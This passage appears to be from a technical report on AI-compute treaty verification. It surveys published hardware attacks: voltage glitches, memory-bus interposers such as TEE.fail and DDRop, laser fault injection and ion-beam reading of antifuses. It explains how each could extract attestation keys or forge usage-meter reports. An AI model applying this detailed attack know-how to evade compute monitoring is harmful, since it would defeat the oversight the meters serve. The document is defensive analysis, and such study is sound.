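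In a normal start, the chip loads its decryption keys and then blocks further access to them. The test program runs before that block, so the researchers could copy the keys and the boot program, which they used to decrypt the next stage of Nvidia's firmware. They also found signs that the boot program contains up to 63 keys for Nvidia's customers, one per company, that let a customer protect its own secrets in an untrusted factory. Nvidia cannot change these keys in chips it has already made.

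Hackers used a different method to extract shared keys from the Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch games console. They had already broken the console's normal start-up protection, so in November 2018 Nintendo moved part of that process to a separate Nvidia security processor on the same chip. *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, by plutooo, describes lowering the voltage just enough that the chip kept running but its encryption circuit made mistakes. The circuit used AES, a cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. If an error occurs in the last two rounds, comparing the wrong and right results reveals information about the key. A few thousand wrong results were enough to calculate all the keys, including one that Nvidia used to sign code for the processor.

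Designers can help protect a key by keeping it in a circuit that can use it but never output it. On AMD's Zen 3 chip, for example, Buhren and colleagues could not read one firmware key and had to use the chip's own encryption circuit to decrypt files. If a meter's signing key were protected this way, an attacker who controlled the firmware could obtain false signatures only from the chip itself. But the circuit would have to detect its own errors, or an attacker could calculate the key from them.

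Shared secrets also make destructive attacks worthwhile. If all chips of a model used the same attestation key, the state could destroy one with an ion beam to extract the key, then forge reports for the rest. A treaty meter should therefore have its own private key, and hold only public keys for checking messages from the manufacturer or the inspectors. The chips in AMD's scheme hold only a fingerprint of the public root key, so taking one apart would not reveal the private root key.

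### What revocation can repair

The original endorsement key lasts as long as the chip. Before 2021, Buhren and others had extracted such keys from Zen 1 processors through a firmware bug. An update could fix the bug, but AMD could not revoke a copied key.

With a later version of the feature, SEV-SNP, AMD introduced an endorsement key that changes with the firmware version. The chip starts from a secret in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly:

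number of hashes = 255 − firmware version

Firmware version 3 receives the secret after 252 hashes, and version 4 receives it after 251. Version 4 can therefore compute version 3's secret by hashing once more, but version 3 cannot compute version 4's because a hash is practically impossible to reverse. If a bug in version 3 exposes its key, AMD can release version 4 and customers can reject reports signed with the older key. The chip repeats this process for each of several firmware components, so updating any of them produces a new key.

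This protects against a leak in the firmware, but Buhren and colleagues had broken the step before it. The version number is a field in the firmware file, and they could now sign their own files. They set the version to 255, so the boot program did not hash the secret. From the unhashed secret, they could calculate the Zen 3 chip's key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released. No update can fix this for a chip whose secret someone has already extracted.

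They propose that the chip mix a hash of the firmware into the secret instead of a version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive its own unique secret, and the resulting key would match no certificate. But every update, however minor, would change the key, and owners could no longer return to an earlier version and keep a valid key. The H100's attestation key already depends on the firmware in this way, but the identity key that certifies it does not. The proposal also depends on the boot program blocking access to the original secret before any other code runs. On the Tegra X1, several people used a glitch to skip the instruction that blocks access to the boot program.

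Revocation can also remove a single chip's key from the list of valid ones, as Nvidia's online service does. This requires someone to know that the key has leaked. Reports signed with a copied key are indistinguishable from genuine ones, and a state that wants to stay undetected will not publish its success. If inspectors find out, perhaps through an informer, they can reject the key from then on, but they cannot tell which earlier reports were false.

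Revoking every key of a model with a faulty boot program would be even more disruptive, because it would invalidate every honest holder's keys as well as the cheats'. If the secret is in fuses, nobody can change it remotely, so the parties would have to replace the chips or go back to guarding them in person.

Manufacturers can repair flaws in updatable software. AMD issued a fix in 2025 after researchers found that its processors accepted forged microcode (low-level instructions for the processor's cores), and customers can confirm from the attestation report that a machine has the fix. These updates depend on the machine's operator cooperating, or at least on customers refusing to use a machine without them. In its May 2026 notice *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, about a way to run unsigned boot software on Zen 3 chips, AMD says that newer firmware blocks the method. For some workstation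 models it instead recommends measures against unauthorized changes to the flash chip, but under a treaty the owner would be the one making those changes.

### Monitors, repeated checks and random delays

Smartcards have long had glitch detectors that monitor the supply voltage and the clock. Nvidia has patented a version for large chips in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another, so a dip does not disable the circuit meant to detect it. Buhren and colleagues consider the idea promising but expect any given detector to miss some shapes of voltage dip. Detection is harder on an accelerator because its power draw changes abruptly as work starts and stops. A monitor sensitive enough to catch every attack would probably also raise false alarms in normal use.

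Protecting the connection to the voltage regulator does not solve the problem either, because the attacker can replace the regulator. Designers could move the regulator inside the chip, but an electromagnetic pulse can cause faults without using the power supply. Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with resistant epoxy and fixed metal shields, which would hinder a casual attacker. The Tegra researchers note that an attacker interested in only one chip could build a new board for it.

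Repeated checks work against any kind of fault. The boot program can make important decisions twice, confirm that each loop finished, and represent "yes" and "no" by values that differ in many bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. On the Zen 3 chip, one glitch succeeded about once in 780 attempts. If an attacker needed two independent successes in the same boot, the chance would be about one in 600,000, and at three seconds per attempt the average wait would grow from 41 minutes to about three weeks. This estimate favors the defender, because one glitch might defeat both checks, and an attacker who can tell when the first glitch has worked can tune the two separately.

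A random delay before the check makes the glitch harder to time, because the attack on AMD's processors relied on the boot program reaching the check at a predictable moment. If the check could happen at any of 50 moments, and a glitch covered only one of them, the average wait for a successful glitch on the Zen 3 chip would rise to about 34 hours. But an attacker who can recognise the check in the chip's power consumption can still time the glitch despite the delay.

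A treaty chip could also record repeated attempts by blowing a fuse at each start, as a meter of power-ups might. Six hours of searching at AMD's rate takes about 6,600 starts, far more than an accelerator needs in years of ordinary use, so the search would leave a conspicuous count. The fuse would have to blow before the check the attacker is trying to bypass, and the chip would have to count resets as well as power-ups. Inspectors would also have to read the count from the chip itself, since a state with the key could forge a report of it.

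### Attacks since 2021

AMD's desktop processors were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* (2023), AMD acknowledged a report from the Berlin university about Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, and rated it as high severity. The attack targeted a security module inside the Secure Processor that stores secrets such as disk-encryption keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, it required roughly $200 in parts and several hours with the machine.

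On 12 August 2025, AMD published two more notices about voltage faults in *Security is a Priority*, its list of security bulletins. They concern a newer desktop chip, the Zen 4 Ryzen 8600G, and the EPYC 7272, the Zen 2 server model that Buhren and colleagues had attacked four years earlier. According to summaries in the Vulners vulnerability database, *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025) and *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), AMD considers both attacks outside its threat model and adds that integrity checks in newer EPYC processors "may deter" such faults. There seems to be no published voltage attack on a Zen 4 or Zen 5 server processor, which is weak evidence for AMD's suggestion.

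AMD sometimes repairs flaws that it places outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. In December 2025 the company released firmware to address it for several server lines, including the Zen 4 EPYC 9004. Attackers may also find easier routes than fault injection. In *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, the hacker tihmstar set out to inject faults into AMD's security processor, but found software bugs instead and used them to reach its highest privilege level. Memory interposers such as TEE.fail's offer another route to attestation keys.

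Microsoft's Xbox One resisted attack for more than twelve years, until Markus Gaasedelen presented a method in March 2026 that needed two successive voltage glitches. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the first glitch made the boot program skip setting up its memory protection, and the second diverted it to Gaasedelen's code. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, which also gives access to the console's security processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the search for working glitches took between about 100,000 and several million restarts, using the console's power consumption and other signals to guide the timing. That is roughly what the calculation for two independent checks would predict. The attack works only on the original version of the console, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox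 One has finally been hacked* (2026).

Raspberry Pi invited people to break the RP2350, which has glitch detectors, and the challenge ended in January 2025 with five different successful attacks. They included a double glitch and a glitch on the reset, which *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* (stacksmashing and nsr, 2025) explains. The company worked with the researchers on an improved revision. Publishing the design and paying people to attack it exposed these weaknesses within months, whereas the Xbox One's weaknesses went undiscovered, or at least unpublished, for over a decade.

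Nvidia confirmed the Tegra X2 attack in 2021 and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. The company evidently knew of these countermeasures earlier, since leaked boot code for a revised Tegra X1 contained most of the software checks that the X2 lacked. But Nvidia's assurance covered only the Tegra line, and the GA100, a data-centre chip from 2020, still misread its fuses when Kate lowered its voltage.

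## Forged attestations without opening a chip: TEE.fail

Buhren and colleagues had to make AMD's security processor malfunction before they could read its key. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025 by researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracts Intel's equivalent key while the processor works normally. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware, like AMD's SEV, that shields a program from the owner of the computer it runs on. Intel's TEEs are SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential mode needs a processor with a TEE beside the GPU, so the attack also undermined attestation for AI accelerators, although the researchers never attacked an accelerator.

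### Ciphertexts that repeat

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, and everything the processor stores there travels over exposed wiring called the memory bus. The processor therefore encrypts a protected program's data before it leaves the chip. In *TEE.fail* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues put an interposer on this bus and recorded the encrypted traffic on DDR5 servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors.

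They did not break the cipher. Intel's memory encryption calculates each ciphertext from three inputs:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer sees only two ciphertexts, and once they know that the program wrote "yes" on one occasion, they can identify every later value.

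Signing an attestation report produces repeated values of this kind. For each of Intel's elliptic-curve signatures, the signing program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a publicly known point on the curve by it. To do this, it first calculates a table of small multiples of the point, then fetches the entry that matches each successive piece of k. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k requires 64 fetches. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to table entries, so each fetch they observed revealed one piece of k.

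Anyone who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key d. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r·d) / k (modulo n)

where h is a hash of the signed message and n is a public constant of the curve. Rearranging gives

d = (s·k − h) / r (modulo n)

and everything on the right is now known. The researchers needed to record only one signing operation.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for desktop processors, did not have this weakness. It kept a tree of version numbers for the protected data, with the top of the tree inside the processor (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The encryption changed with every write, so a repeated value looked different each time. But this bookkeeping took space and time, and programs on the processors Lee and colleagues studied could use at most 93.5 megabytes of protected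 memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the changing encryption to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

### From Intel's key to a borrowed GPU

Intel arranges its keys in a chain, as AMD and Nvidia do. Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine, and an Intel program uses that key to certify a second key, which signs the reports that customers see. Both SGX and TDX depend on this program, which runs in the same encrypted memory as everything else. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies this as the reason an interposer can reach Intel's attestation keys. AMD's endorsement key, by contrast, stays inside the Secure Processor, and the key that Chuang and colleagues extracted on Zen 5 belonged to a customer's program in a protected virtual machine.

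The Intel machine the researchers attacked had all its security updates, and Intel's verification rated it "UpToDate", the highest grade. They used its provisioning key to certify a signing key of their own, which let them sign any report they liked. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest grade, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. As with AMD's keys, one stolen key is enough to deceive a verifier that accepts any genuine processor.

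The last step involved Nvidia. When a customer uses a GPU in confidential mode, the verifier checks reports from both the processor and the GPU. *C8s* (2026) calls the processor the "trust anchor" of this arrangement. Some systems combine the two reports. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the GPU's report goes into a free field of the Intel report, so Intel's signature covers both. An attacker who can forge Intel's signature can put any GPU's report in that field.

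Chuang and colleagues tested this weakness on dstack, a Phala Network tool for running applications inside TDX. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and the check succeeded. They then ran a coding notebook and a chat interface for a language model without any protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

The Nvidia report was genuine because a real GPU had signed it with its own key. But the claim that this GPU belonged to the computer doing the work was false, and the only evidence for it was the forged Intel report. The researchers did not need the GPU's key, so their success is not evidence of how well or badly Nvidia protects it.

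### Cost, time and earlier attacks

Chuang and colleagues built the interposer for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons, second-hand parts and an outdated signal recorder. They contrast this with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, which was the purchase price of the most expensive of three recorders that Lee and colleagues surveyed in 2019. The other two rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so the price of an attack has fallen less than the comparison suggests. A state laboratory could have afforded any of them. The results have changed more than the price. Lee and colleagues used their recordings to recover data from a spell checker and a database program, whereas TEE.fail recovered a key that signs attestations.

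Two earlier attacks targeted the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by researchers from the same two universities, used the same repeating ciphertexts to extract an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, also for less than $1,000. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium, used a module that cost less than 50 euros. The module made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attackers could reach protected data through the wrong address. Intel wrote in its response to TEE.fail, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that both DDR4 attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers. The TEE.fail attack extended the threat to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

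According to the essay from Ritual's developer, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If 10,000 accelerators were installed eight to a server, a host state would have to attack 1,250 servers to get every provisioning key. One bench running day and night would finish in 13 days. The memory modules are made to be unplugged, so this attack, unlike a voltage glitch, requires no soldering on the server itself.

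### Why the weakness remains

Intel and AMD both consider the attack outside the protections they promise for their products. Intel kept its earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Nvidia similarly excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption with microcode, because the encryption is built into the processor's circuitry. Affected processors will therefore stay vulnerable as long as they are in service. In September 2026, Sakurai still thought waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic.

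New encryption that never repeated a ciphertext would stop TEE.fail, but not the attack that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed the same month in *DDRop*. Their interposer makes a DDR5 module discard chosen writes and hides the error from the processor. The processor later reads the old value, which decrypts correctly because it was valid when stored. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its attestation reports. The missing protection is freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest data. The version tree in Intel's desktop design provided this guarantee.

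DDRop is also easier to hide. Earlier DDR5 interposers required bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which a suspicious user might notice. DDRop's interposer is a small board that works at full speed and takes minutes to install.

The hardware changes announced since then do not address the memory bus. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon, but this protects the die and leaves the wires to the memory exposed. Some attacks in 2026 required only software and no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge AMD's reports, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the seed of a Zen 3 server's endorsement keys.

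### Tying a report to one machine

People who rely on TEEs cannot repair the hardware, so they have turned to checking who holds it. Chuang and colleagues discuss verifying that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors on a list of machines known to be in safe places. Ritual's developer reports that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

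Intel's version of the first remedy is the platform ownership endorsement, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the endorsement with the one in Intel's evidence. A report relayed from another machine fails because the identifiers differ. A report signed with a key stolen from another machine also fails, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to a check on Intel's machines.

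Both schemes assume that the owner is honest and keeps attackers away from the listed machines, but under a treaty the owner is the suspected attacker. The host state's own servers would be on the list, and its technicians could extract the provisioning key from one of them and forge a report with the right identifier. If inspectors signed the list themselves, the state could not add machines to it, but this attack would still work.

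Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that an operator could also take an endorsed machine out of its data centre, and it would continue to produce valid evidence until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory. Inspectors could withdraw the endorsement when the machine leaves site A and issue a new one when it arrives at site B. This would prevent anyone from passing off the machine as being at a monitored site during the six-day journey, but it would not reveal whether anyone had switched it on.

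Intel's machines also receive a new identifier after a factory reset, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. Inspectors could therefore void reports forged under the old identity by supervising a reset at site B. But if they then left the server unsupervised, the state could extract the new key in another 15 minutes.

Timing the reply is another way to detect a relay. DCEA, a design described by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, combines evidence from the processor with evidence from a separate security chip and limits the reply time. The time limit would expose a long detour, but its precision depends on the signing time, which Sakurai puts at about 300 to 550 milliseconds for DCEA. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signing time varied by 10 milliseconds, a verifier could not distinguish a chip in the room from one 1,000 kilometres away.

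Binding the report to a secure network connection does not solve the problem either. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The user could verify a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one.

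### Which meters would inherit the failure

Relaying matters less to a treaty inspector than to a cloud customer. The customer wants to know which machine is processing their data, so a genuine report from another machine misleads them. The inspector wants the usage count of one particular accelerator. If that accelerator keeps the count itself and signs it together with the inspector's random number, relaying the report through other computers does not make it less accurate. The inspector could detect a report from a different, idle accelerator by checking its key against the registry. Because such a meter would not depend on the server's processor, TEE.fail would not affect it.

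A meter that runs as a program on the processor would be fully exposed to this attack. The program could run in a protected virtual machine, count the jobs it sends to the GPUs, and include the total in a TDX report. This design is attractive because it needs no new chip and could work with existing servers. But the host state could extract the provisioning key, run any software it liked, and sign a report of 9,314 hours. A program that collects readings from many accelerators and signs only the total would have the same weakness.

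When the processor's report contains the accelerator's, inspectors can trust the accelerator's report only if they verify the accelerator's signature themselves, compare its key with the registry, and check that the signed data include their own random number. If they checked only the processor's signature, or relied on the processor to identify the accelerator, the state could substitute a report from an idle chip, much as Chuang and colleagues used one from another computer.

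DDRop also suggests a way to stop a usage count from rising when an accelerator stores it in a separate flash chip. Skorobogatov had to unsolder the iPhone's memory chip to restore its old contents, but an interposer might discard each new copy of the count, as DDRop discards writes to memory. The accelerator would then sign an outdated count with its genuine key, unless a record inside its own package, such as the row of fuses considered earlier, changed with every copy. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack on an accelerator.

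The signing calculation must also stay inside the package. The H100's main memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so there is no socket for an interposer. Some cheaper accelerators have separate memory chips on the circuit board, and an attacker could solder probes to the wires that connect them to the GPU. If the firmware of such an accelerator stored intermediate values of a signature in those chips under deterministic encryption, an attacker could try to recover the meter's key as Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's.

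## Laser pulses and ion beams: from the RP2350 microcontroller to a modern accelerator

None of the attacks described so far required opening the accelerator's package. If designers kept the count, the key and the signing calculation on the accelerator's own die, and made the chip resist voltage glitches, the host state would have to attack the silicon directly. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on an AI accelerator. The best public evidence comes from a much simpler chip, Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller.

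In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret 128-bit number out of a locked RP2350. Nobody succeeded in the month allowed, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, it then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security team the company had hired, found a fifth attack. The secret was protected much like an attestation key. It was stored in the chip's permanent memory, the chip ran only signed software, and that software blocked access to the secret each time the chip started.

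### Light through the back of the die

Hextree found that the RP2350's glitch detectors, even at their highest sensitivity, miss enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible. Kévin Courdesses avoided the detectors by using a laser, which does not disturb the supply voltage. He ground away part of the package to expose the back of the die and fired a brief laser pulse into it during start-up.

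When it starts, the RP2350 copies its firmware into memory, hashes it, and checks that the hash has a valid signature. Courdesses's pulse made one instruction fail between the copying and the hashing. The chip then hashed a genuine signed program that Courdesses had placed elsewhere, so the signature check passed and the chip ran his unsigned program.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of one hacker's home-made laser system at less than €1,000. Two other hackers, Beaumont and Trowell, have published a design that costs $500 or less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*. Raspberry Pi admitted after the RP2350 challenge that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

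Raspberry Pi strengthened the boot program in a revised chip, the A4, but Ledger used a laser to restore debugging access on that version, which lets an engineer stop the processor and read its memory. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) explains why the attack worked. The stored setting that forbids debugging is well protected, because the chip keeps eight copies and treats debugging as disabled if at least three of them are set. But a single register, which has no copies, can override the setting while the chip runs.

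To find the register on the die, Plin ran a program that kept flipping chosen bits in it while photographing the back of the die with an infrared camera. Subtracting pictures taken with different bits flipping left faint spots of light near the transistors that handled those bits. Plin made five such comparisons, each taking about 11 hours. They narrowed the search so much that Plin found the two sensitive points with a laser scan of only 0.006% of the chip's logic area.

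Once Plin knew the positions, he could restore debugging access in as little as five seconds, and the access lasted until a full reset. The signed firmware had already locked the secret, so this did not reveal it. But the RP2350 has a rescue mode that restarts the chip and stops before any firmware runs. Plin put the chip into this mode, repeated the laser attack, and read out all 128 bits of the secret.

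A usage meter could fail in the same way if its designers protected the stored count in hardware but relied on firmware to lock it at each start. An attacker who stopped the chip before the firmware did this would find the count unlocked. The count should therefore be locked from the moment the chip has power. Plin recommends extending the redundancy to every step from permanent memory to the register that grants access.

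Plin also noticed that pulses cleared bits at many more places than they set them, and often cleared the whole register at once. If a meter ran only while a certain bit was 1, a poorly aimed pulse would be enough to stop it. Designers could make 0 the value for "keep counting", or require an unlikely pattern of several bits to stop the meter.

Ledger's $250,000 setup cost roughly 250 times as much as Courdesses's laser, though both sums are small for a state. Part of the difference is probably due to the targets, since corrupting an instruction takes less precision than setting two chosen bits.

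On an accelerator, cooling would be a bigger problem than money. Large GPUs usually sit face down in their packages, with the cooler on the back of the die, where the laser has to enter. If a fault lasted only until the next reset, the host state would have to put the cooler back while the chip was running, or build a cooler with a window. To falsify a reading, though, the state would need the laser only while the chip answered the inspectors. Inspectors who sent their request remotely would not see the chip open on a laboratory bench.

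### An ion beam that reads antifuses

IOActive, a security company, read the RP2350's permanent memory without switching the chip on. That memory consists of antifuses, which insulate until a high voltage creates a permanent conducting path through them. The insulating layer in modern antifuses is about a nanometre thick, too thin for a scanning electron microscope to show whether it has broken.

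Manufacturers had advertised antifuses as almost impossible to read, and Skorobogatov had once agreed. A transmission electron microscope can show the break in the dielectric, but one laboratory quoted slightly over $3,000 per specimen. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that reading a 256-bit key at that price would cost more than half a million dollars.

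They found a much cheaper way using passive voltage contrast, a method chipmakers use to locate faults. After dissolving the package and polishing away the wiring down to the lowest metal layer, they used a FIB to expose the small metal contacts of the memory cells. They then scanned the contacts with the same beam, whose positively charged ions build up charge on each contact. If the antifuse below has blown, the charge drains into the silicon and the contact appears bright; otherwise the charge stays and the contact appears dark.

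In this memory, two neighbouring cells share each contact, so the picture shows only whether at least one of them has blown. Suppose four bits of a key are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the neighbouring cells are all empty. The contacts will look bright, dark, bright, bright, which reveals the key. If the designer stores the opposite values, 0, 1, 0, 0, in the neighbouring cells, all four contacts will look bright and the picture will reveal nothing about the key. Raspberry Pi recommends this countermeasure. An attacker might still find a way to tell the two cells apart, so the company also advises storing a larger block of such pairs and hashing the block to derive the secret.

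The RP2350 is a 40-nanometre chip. Zonenberg and colleagues took about a day to prepare a sample, and the attack then took a few hours with a focused ion beam (FIB). In a test, they read 2,048 pairs of cells in about an hour. They had needed another three days and two practice chips to work out which cell held which bit. A university laboratory charged about $200 an hour for the FIB, or roughly twice that with an operator. Five hours with an operator would therefore cost about $2,000, a tenth of the price of an A100. Keysight gives a rate of $400 to $600 an hour and estimates that each chip takes several days. That would still be an ordinary laboratory expense.

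Zonenberg and colleagues report that bright and dark contacts differed by more than 100 grey levels, enough for software to tell them apart reliably, though they do not give a bit error rate. Sample preparation was a greater risk than misreading the bits. In one early test, polishing with an argon beam blew every antifuse in the memory and destroyed the data.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new hacking challenge* acknowledges that the A4 does not fix this weakness. The company calls the method painstaking and says it comes "at significant expense". The expense is significant for an attack on a hobbyist's microcontroller, but a secret that protects a billion dollars' worth of accelerators would easily justify it.

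The ion-beam attack gives the attacker the key but destroys the chip, because acid removes its package and polishing removes its wiring. The laser attacks leave the RP2350 working, although Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Security through Transparency* that preparing the chip is irreversible and may destroy it.

None of the five attacks rewired the chip. IOActive only read its memory, and the other attackers disturbed its behaviour long enough to read the secret. To disable a meter permanently, the host state would need a circuit edit, in which a FIB operator cuts a wire or deposits a new one while keeping the chip working. Chipmakers do this to test a design fix before they pay for new production masks. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) lists edits made through the back of the die among the established uses of FIBs.

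### Needles on a certified security chip

The RP2350 is a general-purpose chip with some protection added. Smartcards and similar chips are harder targets because their makers design them to resist attackers who have the chip in hand. The makers also pay laboratories to test that resistance. One of the best-known attacks on such a chip targeted a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip on a computer's main board that stores keys and checks software.

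In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a hardware hacker, described at the Black Hat conference how he had extracted secrets from an Infineon chip used in TPMs. He dissolved the package with acid, got through the protective wire mesh over the circuit without triggering it, and recorded the traffic on the internal data bus with a fine needle.

Tarnovsky needed about six months to develop the attack. As a rough estimate, the labour cost about $100,000 if his time was worth $200,000 a year, and a hundred hours of FIB time at the university's rate would have added $20,000. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible but that they required too much skill to threaten many users. A state that wants keys from its own chips could hire people with that skill.

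The wire mesh covered the front of the die. Hériveaux's *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* describes a similar arrangement in a Microchip security chip that protected the private key of a Bitcoin wallet. The chip had a metal shield on top and sensors for voltage glitches, but no countermeasures against lasers, which can enter from the back.

Good design can limit the damage from a successful attack. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes a laser attack on a security chip whose complete design is public. The pulse made the chip skip its signature check and run the attackers' firmware. The attackers still could not extract the chip's secrets, because dedicated hardware protected them independently of the firmware. A meter's signing key would need the same protection.

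### Does any of this work at 7 to 4 nanometres?

Accelerators have far smaller structures than the RP2350. TSMC makes the A100's GA100 die on a 7 nm process and the H100's die on 4N, a process in its 5 nm family. The process names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip. In a 5 nm process, the centres of neighbouring transistor gates are about 50 nm apart, and those of the finest wires about 30 nm.

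A laser spot is still about a micrometre wide. The GA100's size and transistor count imply an average of 66 transistors per square micrometre, so one spot covers about 50 of them. The two points that Plin had to hit separately on the RP2350 were 1.7 micrometres apart. On a 7 nm chip, the same two bits might lie within a single spot. The whole GA100 die is about 600 times as large as the logic area that Plin had to search. An accelerator's owner also cannot normally run a program that flips the bits of a security register while the camera images the chip.

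There are other obstacles to using an ion beam. More than a dozen layers of metal cover the front of such a die, with the finest wires at the bottom. The transistors are narrow vertical fins instead of the flat structures of the 40 nm generation, so an operator who cuts slightly too deep destroys them. Gallium ions, the usual kind, also lodge in the material around the hole and can change how it conducts. Helium beams can be focused to less than a nanometre, compared with several nanometres for gallium, but helium ions travel further into silicon and leave damage below the surface. The beam's width is therefore a poor guide to the smallest safe edit.

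Chipmakers face the same obstacles when they investigate why a new 5 nm chip does not work, and they have found ways around them. Their tools mostly work from the back of the chip, where an attacker meets no wiring or protective mesh. A 2015 conference paper by von Haartman and colleagues, cited in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), covers optical and needle-probing techniques for the "10 nm technology node and beyond". A state with its own 7 nm production would need a laboratory with such techniques just to run its factory.

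An attacker can also look for larger targets. Signals that cross the chip usually travel along wires in the upper metal layers, which are many times wider than those at the bottom. Permanent memory probably shrinks less than ordinary logic, because it must withstand the high voltage that programs it. Zonenberg and colleagues expect their method to work on antifuses from many manufacturers and at many process sizes, although they have tested only one.

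The H100's identity key may be easier to read than the RP2350's secret. The key is stored in fuses, and the fuses that Kate blew on the GA100 are ordinary ones, not antifuses. According to Zonenberg and colleagues, once the layers above are removed, an electron microscope can usually show which fuses have blown. If the H100 has fuses of this type and Nvidia does not encrypt what they hold, a laboratory could read the identity key from the microscope's images. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest encrypting such secrets with a circuit hidden among millions of ordinary logic gates, so that an attacker would first have to find and understand the circuit.

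There seems to be no published case of anyone extracting a secret from a chip made at 7 nm or below with a laser, an ion beam or optical probing. In September 2026 AMD confirmed in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* that attackers with failure-analysis equipment could optically probe its 7-Series chips through the back of the die. These are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures, and they are made at 28 nm. Another AMD notice, *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, covers an attack that lowers the supply voltage until the chip freezes with its data still in place, so that the attacker can measure it slowly. AMD listed Versal, its 7 nm family, among the products it was still investigating.

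This gap in published research is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Zonenberg and colleagues chose the RP2350 because it was cheap, easy to buy and available without a confidentiality agreement, and because they could program its antifuses themselves. An H100 meets almost none of these conditions. Academic researchers would have to ruin several to learn anything, and a chipmaker's laboratory that succeeded would be unlikely to announce it.

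A state laboratory could therefore probably read a key from a 5 nm accelerator it is willing to destroy, especially if the key sits unencrypted in metal fuses. Altering an accelerator and returning it to work is much less certain. The operator has to find the right wire on a die with tens of billions of transistors, change it without harming its neighbours, and then restore cooling to the thinned chip. A skilled team might manage this on a few chips, but altering thousands would require repeating the work on each one.

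Designers could make the edit harder by spreading copies of the meter's logic across the die, so that one cut does not stop them all. The copies would still send their counts to the same signing circuit, so an attacker would target that circuit. It would help if each copy signed its own count, or if the accelerator stopped computing when the copies disagreed.

### Replacing the chip beside the accelerator

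A host state may not need any of these machines if the meter or its root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board. Server boards often carry such a chip to check the firmware in flash memory before the main processor starts, and Nvidia has reportedly used one made by Microchip for this purpose. A repair technician with a hot-air tool can remove such a chip and solder on another.

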